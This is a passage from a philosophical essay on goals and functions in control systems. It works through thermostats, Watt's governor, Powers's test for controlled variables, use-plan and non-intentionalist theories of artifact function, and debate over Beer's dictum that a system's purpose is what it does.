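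A difference in where the energy comes from may be more helpful, and the 1943 classification by Rosenblueth and colleagues already includes it. When a gust lifts a pendulum, it supplies the energy that later carries the pendulum back down. When an open window cools a room, the energy that rewarms it comes from the heater's fuel, not from the open window. Under the 1943 classification, the pendulum's return is passive, so it can't be purposeful.

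As they stated it, though, this condition is too strict. They counted a bird's soaring flight as passive because its energy comes from the air, so a vulture soaring towards a carcass would not be behaving purposefully. *The Engineering of Purpose* includes the fantail, a small wheel at right angles to a windmill's sails, among early feedback mechanisms, but its behaviour would not count as purposeful either, because all its energy comes from the wind. When the wind changes direction, it turns the fantail, which winds the top of the mill round until the sails face the wind again.

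We can repair the condition by requiring only that the correction use energy from a source other than the disturbance. This includes the bird, the fantail and the thermostat, and excludes the pendulum, the ball and the spring. It is less arbitrary than Nagel's requirement because it rests on a physical difference that doesn't depend on how anyone sorts the variables. But a candle flame also meets the condition, since burning wax powers its recovery after a draught bends it. To exclude the flame, we would have to require something like a sensor, and we would still need to explain what a sensor is.

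### More and less goal-directed

The other option is to stop trying to exclude these cases. Tugby reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener, Braithwaite and Nagel all accepted that plasticity and persistence come in degrees, and that Daniel McShea, Gunnar Babcock, and Lee and McShea have developed the idea since 2012. On this view, the ball in the bowl has a goal, but to a much lower degree than a homing missile. It returns to the bottom from anywhere inside the bowl, but not from outside it. Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have accepted this in 1950, when they gave a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples of goal-directed systems. The compass is hard to reconcile with their earlier classification, since a needle that someone pushes aside swings back with the energy of the push.

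The graded view avoids the need for a sharp boundary, which the spring and the toilet tank make hard to draw. It also explains why the homing missile is a better example of goal-directedness than the ball. But it makes goals extremely common. Even a cup of coffee would be slightly goal-directed, because it cools to room temperature from any higher starting temperature. Whether this is acceptable depends on what we want the concept for. If we want it to identify what thermostats and animals share with no other physical systems, plasticity and persistence alone are not enough.

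If goal-directedness has degrees, systems should be comparable, and the comparison works well when they face the same disturbance. A 10-degree fall in the outdoor temperature lowers the average in the room with the timer by 10 degrees and has almost no effect on the room with the thermostat. The ball and the pendulum do badly by this measure because they recover from a brief push but not from a lasting one. A steady wind that pushes on a pendulum with a force equal to a tenth of its weight holds it almost 6 degrees from the vertical for as long as the wind blows.

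Comparisons between different kinds of system are much less secure. Nagel's measure is the range of variations for which a system compensates. Opening the window halves the heating system's range of outdoor temperatures, from 45 degrees to 22.5, but we can't say whether a range of 22.5 degrees is wider than the ball's range of 20 centimetres in the bowl. Counting the kinds of disturbance that a system can handle doesn't solve this, because someone has to decide whether an open window and a draughty door are one kind or two. A ranking of thermostats, balls and missiles is therefore description-dependent, but it is not attitude-dependent, because once we have fixed the variables and the disturbances, the amount of compensation is the same whatever anyone thinks of the system.

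## Which goal a control system has

The goal "a room at 20 °C" has two parts, a variable (the room's temperature) and a value for it. An account of goals has to explain how the facts about a system determine both. This is harder for a system that never reaches its goal than for one that works, whose goal seems to be whatever outcome it keeps reaching.

### The cat at the empty mousehole

The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat is presumably trying to catch a mouse, but it catches nothing, and its crouching would look the same if it were waiting for a bird. Tugby (2024) discusses this example as "the problem of failure" in *The property of goal-directedness*. One critic, Nissen, called accounts such as Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories because they do not cover goals that are rarely or never achieved.

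Okasha gives the example of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. This is a difficult case for the 1943 definition, which requires signals from the goal to correct the behaviour, because a stream that no longer exists sends no signals. The machine that steers towards a light and swings wider until it misses is also a difficult case. If it always overshoots, a theory that defines goals by results would seem to imply that it is trying to miss.

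The heated room can fail in the same way. Its heater can keep it at most 45 degrees warmer than the air outdoors, so on a night at −30 °C, with the dial at 20, the heater runs constantly and the room settles at 15 °C. The same thing would happen if the dial were at 25, or if the switch had jammed closed and the heater weren't regulating anything, so the three systems can't be told apart by what they do that night.

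### What the system would have done

The obvious reply is that the rooms would have behaved differently from one another on a milder night. At −5 °C, the first room would have averaged 20 °C and the second 25 °C, while the room with the jammed switch would have reached 40 °C. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it. On this view, a system's goal depends on counterfactuals, which are truths about what it would do in circumstances that may never arise.

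Tugby thinks the best hope of defining goals without assuming purposes is to use counterfactuals, but he doubts that this works. Philosophers had already tried to define dispositions, such as fragility and solubility, in the same way, and he shows that the same kinds of counterexample affect both kinds of definition.

One kind of counterexample comes from the philosopher C. B. Martin. We might say that a wire is live if current would flow from it into any conductor that touched it. Martin imagined a machine that cuts the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until something touches it, yet no current would flow if something did. In Tugby's version for goals, the cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner produces some salmon just as one appears, and the cat loses interest in the mouse. A thermostat that turned its own dial down to 5 °C whenever someone opened a window would be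 similar. With the windows shut, its goal is 20 °C, but it would not restore 20 °C if one were opened.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed repairing the account of dispositions by adding that the object must keep the internal property behind the disposition for long enough. For the thermostat, we would add that the dial stays where it is. This deals with changes inside the system but not with interference from outside. A pile of uranium above a certain mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent the reaction by absorbing radiation, apparently without changing the uranium's own properties. In Tugby's parallel case, a bird of prey keeps missing because its prey casts confusing shadows.

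The counterfactual can also be true when the disposition is missing. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break if struck near someone who hates the noise so much that he tears the dish apart. Likewise, a bird that regularly wounds its prey without killing it behaves as if wounding were its goal, even if it is trying to kill.

We could add the condition that nothing gets in the way. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield considered such a condition, although he didn't hold the theory himself. Tugby objects that nobody could list every possible obstacle. And if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the definition means only that the cat would catch a mouse unless something prevented it, which is trivially true and equally true of a stone.

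Tugby does not claim to have proved that no definition could succeed. He mentions Manley and Wasserman's proposal that an object has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. Applied to goals, this would stop one freak event, such as the salmon's arrival, from mattering. But the proposal does not specify which cases are relevant or what proportion is suitable, and Tugby notes that it too faces a charge of triviality.

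The charge is less damaging for a thermostat than for a cat, because we can describe its favourable conditions in physical terms. Suppose the dial is at 20, the wiring is intact, the window is closed and the outdoor temperature is between −25 and 20 °C. The claim that the room would then average 20 °C is not trivial, because it is false of the heater with the jammed switch. But writing such a list requires understanding the particular device, and the list would be no use for a salmon. Tugby's argument is therefore a serious problem for a general definition of goals, though we can still use counterfactuals to find the goal of a particular system.

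Scheffler also raised what he called the difficulty of multiple goals. The cat crouching at the mousehole would chase a mouse if one appeared, but it would also go after a bowl of cream. If every such counterfactual gives the cat a goal, then it is crouching in order to get cream. We could instead ask what the crouching depends on. If the cat leaves when someone plugs the mousehole, but stays when someone empties the cream jug in the kitchen, that suggests it is crouching to catch a mouse. This question is better because it concerns what the cat is doing now, not everything it would pursue given the chance.

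### Goals as powers

Tugby suggests that the counterfactuals are true because the system has its goal, and that having the goal does not consist in their being true. Some philosophers believe in powers, which are real properties directed by nature at a certain outcome, whether or not it occurs. A fragile glass, for example, has the power to break even if it never does. Tugby suggests that being goal-directed is a power of this kind, found in complex systems that are plastic and persistent. The cat's goal would then be to catch a mouse even if no mouse ever came.

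Philosophers disagree about what a power's "directedness" is. Some compare it to the way a thought can be about something that doesn't exist, others treat it as a relation between properties, and others treat it as a basic fact with no further explanation. Tugby leaves this open. He also admits that his account may have trouble with impossible goals, such as finding the largest prime number, since it is unclear how anything could have a power to do the impossible. And if a power needs little complexity to count as a goal, most or even all powers may turn out to be goals.

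For control systems, the proposal has two weaknesses. We can already explain why the room would return to 20 °C by describing the sensor, the switch and the heater, so it isn't obvious what an irreducible goal adds. Tugby could reply that these parts have powers of their own, and that a power can depend on simpler powers without being reducible to them. We also can't tell from his proposal which power is the goal. A heating system has the power to keep the room near 20 °C and the power to keep its sensor near 20 °C. It usually does both, but it can do one without the other.

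### What the loop controls

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, complained that both sides in the dispute over purpose had accepted the idea of feedback more or less intuitively. Critics such as Taylor and Scheffler objected mainly to the word "teleological" and to the neglect of what is inside the system. They paid less attention to what a feedback loop keeps steady.

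William Powers (1978) argued in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* that a control system controls its input, meaning what it senses, and varies its output as much as necessary to do so. He thought engineers and psychologists were both wrong to hold the usual view that it controls its output. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a book chapter on Powers's work, gives the example of a car's cruise control, which lets a driver predict how long a journey will take but not how much fuel the car will use, since the fuel supply has to change with every hill and headwind.

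Users rarely notice the difference, because designers take care to hide it. Powers explained that designers have to make the input depend strictly on the effect the user wants, and protect it from every other influence. If they succeed, controlling the input also controls the effect. A thermostat near a fireplace lacks this protection, so it can hold its sensor at the set temperature while the rest of the house gets cold.

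A short calculation makes this precise. An on-off switch would complicate the arithmetic, so suppose that the heater's output is proportional to the error. Let $r$ be the set point, $s$ the temperature at the sensor, $T$ the temperature of the room, and $d$ the temperature the room would have without heating. Let $b$ be the extra warmth that a nearby lamp gives the sensor without noticeably warming the room. When everything has settled,

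$$T = K(r - s) + d, \qquad s = T + b$$

where $K$, the gain, is the number of degrees by which the heater warms the room for each degree of error. Combining the two equations gives

$$T = \frac{K(r-b) + d}{1+K}, \qquad s = \frac{Kr + d + b}{1+K}$$

With $K = 50$, $r = 20$, $d = 5$ and the lamp off ($b = 0$), the room settles at 19.7 °C. It stays slightly below 20 °C because this heater gives heat only when there is some error. With the lamp on ($b = 3$), the room settles at 16.8 °C, while the sensor reads 19.8 °C.

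The second pair of equations shows that weather and lamplight each shift the sensor's temperature by only 1/51 of a degree per degree of disturbance. The weather shifts the room's temperature by the same amount, but each degree that the lamp adds at the sensor lowers the room's temperature by 50/51 of a degree. A higher gain wouldn't solve the problem, because the room would still stay below 17 °C while the lamp was on.

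### Disturbing the candidates

Powers proposed a test for what a system controls. We choose a variable that the system might be controlling and apply a disturbance that would change that variable if the system did nothing. If the system's action cancels most of the change, the system may be controlling that variable. If the variable changes as much as we would expect without control, the system isn't controlling it.

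The table applies the test to the room and the sensor. Both start at 19.7 °C, and each disturbance acts alone.

| Disturbance | Candidate | If the heater's output stayed the same | When the heater responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ falls from 5 to −5 °C | Room | 9.7 °C | 19.5 °C |
| $d$ falls from 5 to −5 °C | Sensor | 9.7 °C | 19.5 °C |
| Lamp adds 3 degrees | Room | 19.7 °C | 16.8 °C |
| Lamp adds 3 degrees | Sensor | 22.7 °C | 19.8 °C |

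Cold weather cannot show whether the system controls the room's temperature or the temperature at the sensor, because the system keeps both steady against the cold. The lamp distinguishes them because the room would have stayed at 19.7 °C if the heating system had not responded, and the response cooled the room. So the system controls the temperature at the sensor, and the room's temperature follows only as long as the two agree.

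In Powers's simplest experiment applying the test to people, someone used a control stick to keep a bar of light at a target height on a screen while a computer pushed the bar up and down at random. The person could see the bar but not the disturbance. The bar stayed within about 2% of full scale from the target, and the stick's movements were nearly a mirror image of the disturbance, with a correlation above 0.99. The correlation between the bar's position and the stick's was normally below 0.1. A researcher looking for the variable most closely correlated with the person's movements would therefore have dismissed the bar's position, which the person was controlling.

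In a harder version, the screen showed four bars, each with its own random disturbance, and the stick moved all of them at once. The person chose one to hold steady. Powers calculated how much each bar would vary if the effects of the stick and the disturbance merely added together, and compared this with how much it did vary. Only the chosen bar moved far less than expected. As a check, he covered the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard, and the person lost control of it. Covering the other bars made no difference. This check matters because a system can't control a variable it doesn't sense.

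Powers thought that the same analysis explained some animal experiments. Suppose a rat gets a food pellet for every 10 presses of a lever and settles at 20 presses a minute, which gives it 2 pellets a minute. If the rat is controlling its food supply, it should press 40 times a minute when each pellet requires 20 presses. If instead the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, the rat should halve its original rate, and with two free pellets it should stop. These numbers are illustrative, but Powers reported that both patterns agree with researchers' findings. The patterns would be hard to explain if the rat's goal were to press the lever.

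A researcher using the test can find only the variables they think to test. Powers also asked people to keep some other feature of the four bars constant, such as the gap between two bars or the alignment of three, and there were at least 16 possibilities. When someone kept two bars level, both drifted up and down together, so a researcher who looked only at the position of each bar could have missed what the person was doing.

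A person may also control several things at once without any doubt about what they are. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* gives the example of a Mr Smith walking to a shop. If he turns round when told that the shop has run out of newspapers but a machine in the other direction has some, he was probably going for a paper. He may want the paper to check share prices, and want to check them so that he can retire comfortably. Powers explained such chains as a hierarchy, in which one control system sets the reference value for another. Each goal then belongs to a different loop. A simple thermostat has only one loop, so a hierarchy can't explain why it seems to have two goals.

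### What the goal is now

With the lamp on, there are three plausible descriptions of the heating system.

Its goal may still be a room at 20 °C, which it is now failing to reach. Most people would say so, and this answer fits the owners' purpose in buying it.

The system's goal may instead be to keep its sensor at 20 °C. On this description, the system is working correctly, even though its owners have a problem. Powers's analysis favours this answer. Apart from the test result, there is another reason to prefer it that isn't just a matter of taste. The steady sensor temperature explains why the room temperature is usually steady, but a steady room temperature doesn't explain what happens when someone switches on the lamp.

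The remaining possibility is that its goal is now a room at about 17 °C. There is evidence for this. If the lamp stays on and $d$ falls by 10 degrees, the room cools only from 16.8 to 16.6 °C. By the standard of plasticity and persistence, the system is as directed at this lower temperature as it was at 20 °C before. The formula for $T$ also contains $r$ and $b$ only in the combination $r - b$, so turning the dial down to 17 with the lamp off has the same effect on the room and the heater as leaving it at 20 with the lamp on. Someone who could observe only the room and the heater, in any weather, could not tell a system whose sensor reads too high from one with a lower set point.

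We can tell them apart by the sensor, which reads 19.8 °C in one case and 16.8 °C in the other. But that means looking at part of the system's inner workings, which the early cyberneticians had hoped to ignore.

Powers's answer is less convincing for people. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* describes a woman, Mary, who flies across the United States to visit her sick son, and suggests that she is controlling her perception of herself as a good mother. It seems more natural to say that she wants to be with her son. If she only wanted a certain perception, a convincing illusion of the visit would satisfy her equally well, but most parents would refuse one. A defender of Powers could say that Mary also controls for signs that she is being deceived, and that knowing about the illusion would disturb that perception. That explains why she would refuse the illusion, but not why, if she discovered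 afterwards that she had been fooled, she would think she had never got what she wanted. A thermostat makes no such judgment, so describing its goal as keeping its sensor at 20 °C leaves out nothing of this kind.

### Goals as inner states

Since outward behaviour does not determine the goal, Okasha thinks it better to drop the behaviourist approach and appeal to something inside the system. For the thermostat, the dial setting is an obvious candidate. It shows whether the system is failing to reach 20 °C or 25 °C on a bitterly cold night. It also rules out the idea that the lamp has given the system a goal of 17 °C, because the dial is still at 20.

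Living bodies seem to have settings as well. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* gives the example of fever. Early in a fever, people feel cold and shiver even though their temperature may already be above normal, because the temperature their body works to maintain has risen. When the fever breaks, this setting drops again and they sweat until they have cooled down. The setting explains the early shivering better than the body's usual temperature does, because the body is still warming towards the setting. According to the chapter, it is not yet completely clear how the body changes this setting.

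One view, which Okasha attributes to Woodfield, is that our core concept of a goal involves wanting something, and that we extend it to any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. The analogy works fairly well for a thermostat. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* uses one to illustrate how beliefs and desires explain behaviour. The thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will make it so, and closes the switch. In these terms, the lamp has changed what the thermostat "thinks" but not what it "wants", so the goal is still a room at 20 °C.

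The analogy is less helpful for other processes that biologists have called goal-directed. Nagel objected that whatever in a tadpole's genes leads it to become a frog doesn't resemble a desire in any useful sense. Okasha agrees with him about the tadpole.

Mayr explains goals without appealing to wants. He holds that a program, a set of instructions produced by evolution, exists before the process begins, starts it and encodes its endpoint. Feedback only makes the process more accurate. This accounts for the salmon, whose program would specify its home stream even if the stream had dried up. Nagel objected that we can't see the program and so must recognise goals in some other way. Okasha replies that this confuses how we find out that a process has a goal with what gives it one. He objects instead that genes are not a fixed set of instructions, because whether and how they act often depends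 on the environment. He therefore thinks "program" is at best a metaphor.

Okasha's more promising alternative is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. In the simplest case, the system compares this state with how things are and acts on the difference. The representation needn't be conscious. Okasha says that some but not all animal behaviour works this way. He doubts that the idea covers the growth of an embryo, because it is controversial whether genes represent anything. Tugby finds it hard to see how simple machines could literally contain representations.

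### A regulator with no dial

Watt's governor is a difficult case for all these views. Two heavy balls hang on arms from a spindle that the engine turns. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve a little. As it slows, they drop and the valve opens. If we ignore the weight of the linkage, arms of length $L$ on a spindle turning at angular speed $\omega$ hang at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, where

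$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{L\omega^2}$$

and $g$ is the strength of gravity. Arms 30 centimetres long hang at about 34° at 60 revolutions per minute, and at more than 50° at 70. Suppose the engine settles at 60. No part of the governor is set to "60" in the way that a dial is set to 20, and no part compares the actual speed with a stored one. The speed results from the length of the arms, the shape of the linkage, gravity and the engine's load.

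A cruise control, by contrast, stores the chosen speed as an electrical signal when the driver presses a button, and subtracts the measured speed from it. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* nevertheless calls the two devices identical in function. If a goal has to be a separate inner state, the cruise control has a goal and the governor doesn't, although both hold a speed steady against disturbances. That would be surprising, because Nagel treated the governor as a model of a goal-directed system.

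An engineer can change the target speed by adjusting the linkage, but this doesn't show that the linkage represents that speed, because the speed depends on gravity in the same way. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the arms would reach 34° at only about 24 revolutions per minute instead of 60, and nobody would say that the Earth's gravity represents a speed of 60. We could count only the parts inside the device, but then the shape of a bowl would seem to represent the place where a ball comes to rest, and the ball in the bowl would have a goal after all. To exclude the ball, representation has to be more than an influence on where the system settles, and it is then doubtful that the governor contains any representation.

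Powers defined the reference value as the value of the input when there is no net disturbance. This definition requires no assumptions about what is inside the system, so we can use it to find a target value for the governor without looking for a representation. We run the engine under its normal load, note the speed, and check whether the governor keeps the engine close to that speed when the load changes. Someone has to decide which load is normal, so the exact value is description-dependent, but the choice makes little difference if control is good. In the heated room, moving the zero point for the disturbance by 20 degrees changes the reference value by only 0.4 degrees.

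The method does not solve the problem of the lamp. If the belt between the engine and the governor begins to slip, the spindle turns more slowly than it should for a given engine speed. The governor then opens the valve until the spindle is back at about 60 revolutions per minute, which makes the engine run too fast. Powers would say that the governor controls the speed of the spindle, and the test would support him.

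A dial would not settle which goal the system has either, because it gives a value but not the variable to which the value applies. The thermostat compares the 20 on its dial with its sensor's reading, and it works the same way whether we take that reading to be about the room or only about the sensor. To say that the lamp makes the thermostat's reading wrong, or that the slipping belt makes the governor's wrong, we have to assume that the thermostat is supposed to measure the room and the governor the engine. That is a claim about what the devices are for, and so about their functions.

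## Functions given by designers and users

The obvious reason to say that a thermostat is supposed to measure the temperature of the room is that a company designed it to do so and its owners bought it for that purpose. According to *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, stating an artifact's function typically means stating what its maker intended. Three cases from Wright's 1973 paper suggest that intentions matter more than what the artifact does or how useful it is.

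Wright held that the function of a car's windshield-washer switch is to turn on the washer, even if the switch is defective from the factory and never works, because that is what its designers designed it to do. He also imagined never again needing to read the second hand on his watch. Its function would still be to make seconds easier to read. A belt buckle that happens to stop a bullet functions as a shield on that occasion, but its function is to fasten a belt.

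These cases are a problem for the philosopher Robert Cummins's 1975 theory of functions. *Technical Functions* (Houkes and Vermaas, 2010) summarises the theory as saying that an item's functions are roughly its causal contributions to the systems that contain it. The defective switch contributes nothing to washing the windshield, and a working thermostat also makes contributions that are not its function, such as clicking and taking up space on the wall. The theory therefore needs a way to pick out the right contributions, and if people's intentions do this, we need to know whose intentions count. According to Houkes and Vermaas, Alexander Graham Bell developed the first telephone to help people who were hard of hearing. Later engineers adapted it for general communication, and some parents use a telephone to listen in on a sleeping child.

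### Use plans

Houkes and Vermaas start with what people do with artifacts. *Use plans*, a chapter on their approach, defines a use plan as a plan for achieving certain goals that involves using one or more objects. Using an artifact means carrying out such a plan, and *Developing plans of use* describes designing as developing one. The plan for a room thermostat might be to fix it to an inside wall away from lamps and fireplaces, connect it to the heater, and turn the dial to the temperature you want.

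The plan works only if the air at the sensor is about as warm as the rest of the room, which is why the instructions specify where to put the thermostat. Someone who puts it near the lamp has departed from the plan. The thermostat isn't broken, but its reading is wrong by the plan's standard, although nothing in its mechanism distinguishes the lamp's warmth from the room's.

Houkes and Vermaas then set conditions for when we are justified in ascribing a function to an artifact. To ascribe the function of controlling the heater to a thermostat, we must believe that it can switch the heater according to temperature, and that this ability is part of why the plan succeeds. We also need grounds for these beliefs, such as a test or the manufacturer's word. Finally, the people who developed the plan must have chosen the thermostat for this ability and told others about the plan. Houkes and Vermaas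 call this the ICE theory because it combines elements of intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories of function.

The demand for grounds matters because users are sometimes mistaken. Turning the dial higher doesn't make an on-off heater warm a room faster, but many people set it to 30 °C in a cold room because they think it will. If it is 5 °C outdoors, a room that starts at 15 °C reaches 20 °C in about an hour and a half with the dial at either 21 or 30, because the heater runs constantly in both cases. Anyone can find this out by testing the thermostat. Speeding up the heating is therefore not a function of the thermostat, even if someone sincerely uses it for that.

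The defective washer switch is a harder case for the theory. A driver who has read the car's manual has good reason to believe that the switch can turn on the washer, so she can ascribe that function to it. Once she learns that the switch is broken, she no longer believes this, yet we would still say that the switch is for turning on the washer. A defender of the theory could answer that switches of this design have the capacity and that hers needs repair. That seems reasonable, but it assigns the function to the design rather than to the individual switch.

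### The thermostat in the greenhouse

Suppose a gardener moves an old thermostat from the house to a greenhouse full of seedlings. She sets it to 5 °C and connects a bell in place of the heater. When the sensor cools below 4.5 °C, the switch closes, the bell rings in her bedroom, and she gets up to light a stove.

The thermostat works as before, but it no longer belongs to an automatic control system. The bell can't warm the greenhouse, so the thermostat and bell alone don't have the goal of keeping the frost out. They belong to a system with that goal only if we also include the stove and a gardener who responds to the bell. Yet the thermostat now seems to have the function of warning her about frost.

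Houkes and Vermaas can agree, because they count innovative users as designers. The gardener has worked out a new use plan and chosen the thermostat for a capacity it has. If she explains the plan to the neighbour who looks after the greenhouse when she is away, he can justifiably call the thermostat a frost alarm too. In *Produced to Use* (2009), Houkes and Vermaas also argue against the view that artifacts have their functions essentially. The gardener's thermostat supports their argument, since it seems to be the same object with a different function.

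They still want to distinguish an artifact's few lasting "proper" functions from its passing "accidental" ones. People accept some uses more readily than others. Manufacturers exclude improper use from their warranties, and standing on a chair to change a light bulb is more acceptable than driving a car into a shopfront. By this standard, running a heater is probably still the thermostat's proper function, and serving as a frost alarm is an accidental one. So if the manufacturer and the gardener disagree about what the thermostat is for, each can be right relative to a plan. The manufacturer has the better claim about its proper function, but that doesn't make the gardener wrong to call it a frost alarm.

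The philosopher Beth Preston gives individual intentions much less authority in *A Philosophy of Material Culture* (2012). She starts from how people produce and use things, and defends a "non-intentionalist" account of function. Roughly, an artifact has a proper function if that function helps explain how people used earlier artifacts of its kind, and if this use led people to make more of them. An artifact can also have a system function, the role it plays in its present arrangement. Barry Allen, reviewing the book, highlights her point that almost any use of artifacts is to some degree collaborative. Even the gardener working alone relies on people who made thermostats, bells and wire, and on customs of using them.

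On Preston's theory, the thermostat in the greenhouse has the system function of warning about frost, but its proper function is still to regulate heating. Neither the gardener's intentions nor an announcement by the manufacturer can change its proper function. But if other gardeners copied her, and a company started making thermostats with bells because the earlier ones had saved so many seedlings, warning about frost would be a proper function of the new devices. When designers and users disagree, the proper function depends on the pattern of use that keeps the thing in production. Bell's intentions therefore don't affect the proper function of a modern telephone, if people kept making telephones because they allowed conversation at a distance.

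Preston's theory deals easily with the defective washer switch, since earlier switches of that kind did turn on washers and people kept making them for that reason. It has more difficulty with the first artifact of a new kind. Suppose the damper on Drebbel's first incubator had stuck and the eggs had overheated. If there were no earlier dampers of that kind, then on Preston's theory this one had no proper function, so it didn't malfunction. Houkes and Vermaas say that a theory of artifacts should handle innovation, among other things, and on their theory the damper has a function as soon as there is a suitable plan. Preston could reply that the damper's failure to do what Drebbel wanted is enough to explain why he would repair it. But Drebbel would surely have said that it wasn't doing what it was supposed to do, and there seems to be no good reason to correct him.

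Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, also argues that the common view that function depends on the maker's intentions is fatally flawed. The greenhouse example is evidence against the simplest version of that view, because nobody at the factory had frost alarms in mind. Function could still depend on the user's intentions, since the gardener did have that use in mind.

### Turning the dial

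Several people contribute to what a thermostat does, so there may be more than one intention behind it. In *Technical Artefacts and Agentive Roles*, Houkes and Vermaas distinguish the roles of user, maker, product designer and manufacturer, and for a thermostat we can add the installer.

The designer gives the thermostat the capacity to hold any temperature within a range, say from 5 to 30 °C. The installer decides where to put the sensor, and so which air the system keeps warm. If the installer puts it in the hall, the system will hold the hall at the set temperature, and the living room may be much colder. The user chooses the temperature, say 20 °C, by turning the dial. One person can do all of this, but a goal of 20 °C in the living room still requires all three contributions.

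The user's turn of the dial causes the system to have the goal of 20 °C, but the user's choice isn't part of what it is for the system to have that goal. If a cat brushes against the dial and changes the set point to 18 °C, the system will hold the room at 18 °C on cold nights and after someone opens a window, just as it would if a person had chosen that value. Some other facts do consist partly in people's choices. If a landlord and a tenant agree on a temperature of 20 °C for a flat, their agreement is what makes it the agreed temperature, and an accident like the cat's can't change it.

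A misprinted dial supports the same point. If the numbers are two degrees out, a user who turns the dial to "20" may get a room at 22 °C. She intended 20, but the system compensates for disturbances around 22. The value of the goal is therefore the mechanism's present setting, and the user's choice is only the usual cause of that setting. We would expect this on the system-property theory, which is based on a system's present organisation rather than its origin.

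The answer changes if the user remains part of the loop. Suppose she turns the dial up whenever she feels chilly and down whenever she feels too warm. She, the thermostat, the heater and the room then form a larger control system that keeps her comfortable. What she finds comfortable serves as the reference for the larger system, as the dial setting does for the smaller one, and the larger system sets the dial much as one control system sets the reference for another in Powers's hierarchy. Her preferences are therefore part of the larger system's goal, while the smaller system's goal at any moment still depends on the dial. Someone has to specify which system they mean, but they don't then need to ask her what the smaller system's goal is.

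### A weapon with the wrong victims

If a dial is misprinted, the system's goal is two degrees off from what the user wanted. A mismatch is much more harmful in the weapon that Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined in 1950, because its unintended targets are, in Tugby's description, innocent victims.

For example, a missile might steer towards the hottest object ahead. Its designers want it to destroy enemy bombers, and in their tests the bombers' engines are always the hottest objects in the sky. In use, the missile meets an airliner with hotter engines, turns whenever the airliner turns, and hits it. Nothing in the missile distinguishes bombers from airliners, so we have no grounds for saying that it was trying to hit a bomber and mistook the airliner for one. If a bomber glided past with cold engines, the missile would steer towards a burning barn instead. Powers's disturbance test would show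 that it steers by heat.

The missile therefore has the function of destroying bombers and the goal of reaching the hottest object, and these conflict whenever the hottest object isn't a bomber. We need its function to explain why the designers will be horrified and why they ought to recall it for changes. An airline pilot trying to escape needs to know its goal. She may be able to divert the missile by dropping a burning flare, because it follows heat regardless of what its designers intended.

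Tugby gives a further reason not to define a machine's goal by its designer's intentions. Doing so would explain one kind of purpose by another, which the system-property theory aims to avoid. This objection is weaker against an intentional theory of artifact functions, which can take people's purposes for granted and explain how artifacts acquire functions from them.

### Beer's dictum

The cybernetician and management consultant Stafford Beer would have judged the missile by what it does rather than by what its designers intended. *Anthony Stafford Beer*, a collection of quotations, quotes his 1985 book: "The purpose of a system is what it does." Beer added that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do. *A System Is Designed to Do Exactly What It Does, Or* (Jose, 2022) also quotes him as saying that a good observer will "impute the purpose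 of the system from its actions".

Some people take the dictum to be about design. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting from the assumption that a system's outputs are precisely what it was designed to produce. This may be a useful starting point for an investigation, but it isn't true of every system, since the washer switch does nothing and nobody designed it that way.

Scott Alexander attacked the dictum in April 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that if it were true, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of the New York bus system would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital tries to cure everyone and often fails, and the emissions are a side effect of moving people around. Wright's distinctions cover both examples, since a thing can fail to perform its function, as the switch does, and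 can have effects that aren't its function, as the buckle does. If "purpose" means function, Beer's dictum rules out both possibilities.

Alexander published many replies, with his answers, in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, whose title uses the dictum's initials. One reader said Beer meant only that an outsider can't tell which behaviour someone intended, and so has to treat the system as a black box. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow adopted a similar method in 1943. Alexander accepted the black-box approach as a method for specialists but thought it a poor way to understand institutions, because we usually know a lot about what the people in them want.

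Another reader pointed out that Beer's clients were managers who defended failing systems by repeating what the systems were for. The reader argued that managers who know a system's results and keep it running have tacitly accepted those results as its real purpose. Alexander agreed that the dictum makes more sense as a reply to someone who uses good intentions as an excuse for never changing anything, but he doubted that many people do so. Even if they do, the reader's argument would also imply that patients' deaths are part of a hospital's real purpose. A hospital's managers know that some patients will die, but they keep it open because closing it would be worse.

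Alexander's best argument is about prediction. Suppose the hospital is about to raise its cure rate from 66% to 70%. If its purpose were to cure 66%, someone there should be looking for a way to bring the rate back down, but anyone who suggested this would lose their job. This is a test for a goal, though Alexander doesn't call it one. The hospital doesn't compensate for a rise in the cure rate, so the 66% rate is a result of its work and not something it controls. Similarly, if a heater runs constantly on a very cold night and the room settles at 15 °C, that temperature isn't the heating system's goal.

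With that correction, Beer's view has some merit. A reader described a civil service whose official aim is rapid innovation but whose incentives reward caution. Alexander replied that "purpose" and "goal" are synonyms, and that we should say the service has the goal of rapid change but fails to reach it. Yet suppose that each time a minister speeds up decisions, officials add new checks until the old pace returns. The service would then be compensating for a disturbance, which would be evidence that it is directed at keeping the old pace, whether or not anyone intended this. Its official function could still be to deliver change. Alexander conceded that inferring a purpose from behaviour makes sense for a system with no designer and no humans in it. The missile shows that it also makes sense for some systems with designers, as long as we call the inferred purpose a goal and don't conclude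 that the designers wanted it.

What a system does also depends on where we draw its boundary, so we have to say which system we mean. When a reader claimed that his government was raising house prices on purpose, Alexander replied that a housing bureau might be making homes slightly cheaper while other parts of the government and the market made them much more expensive.

### Mistaken onlookers

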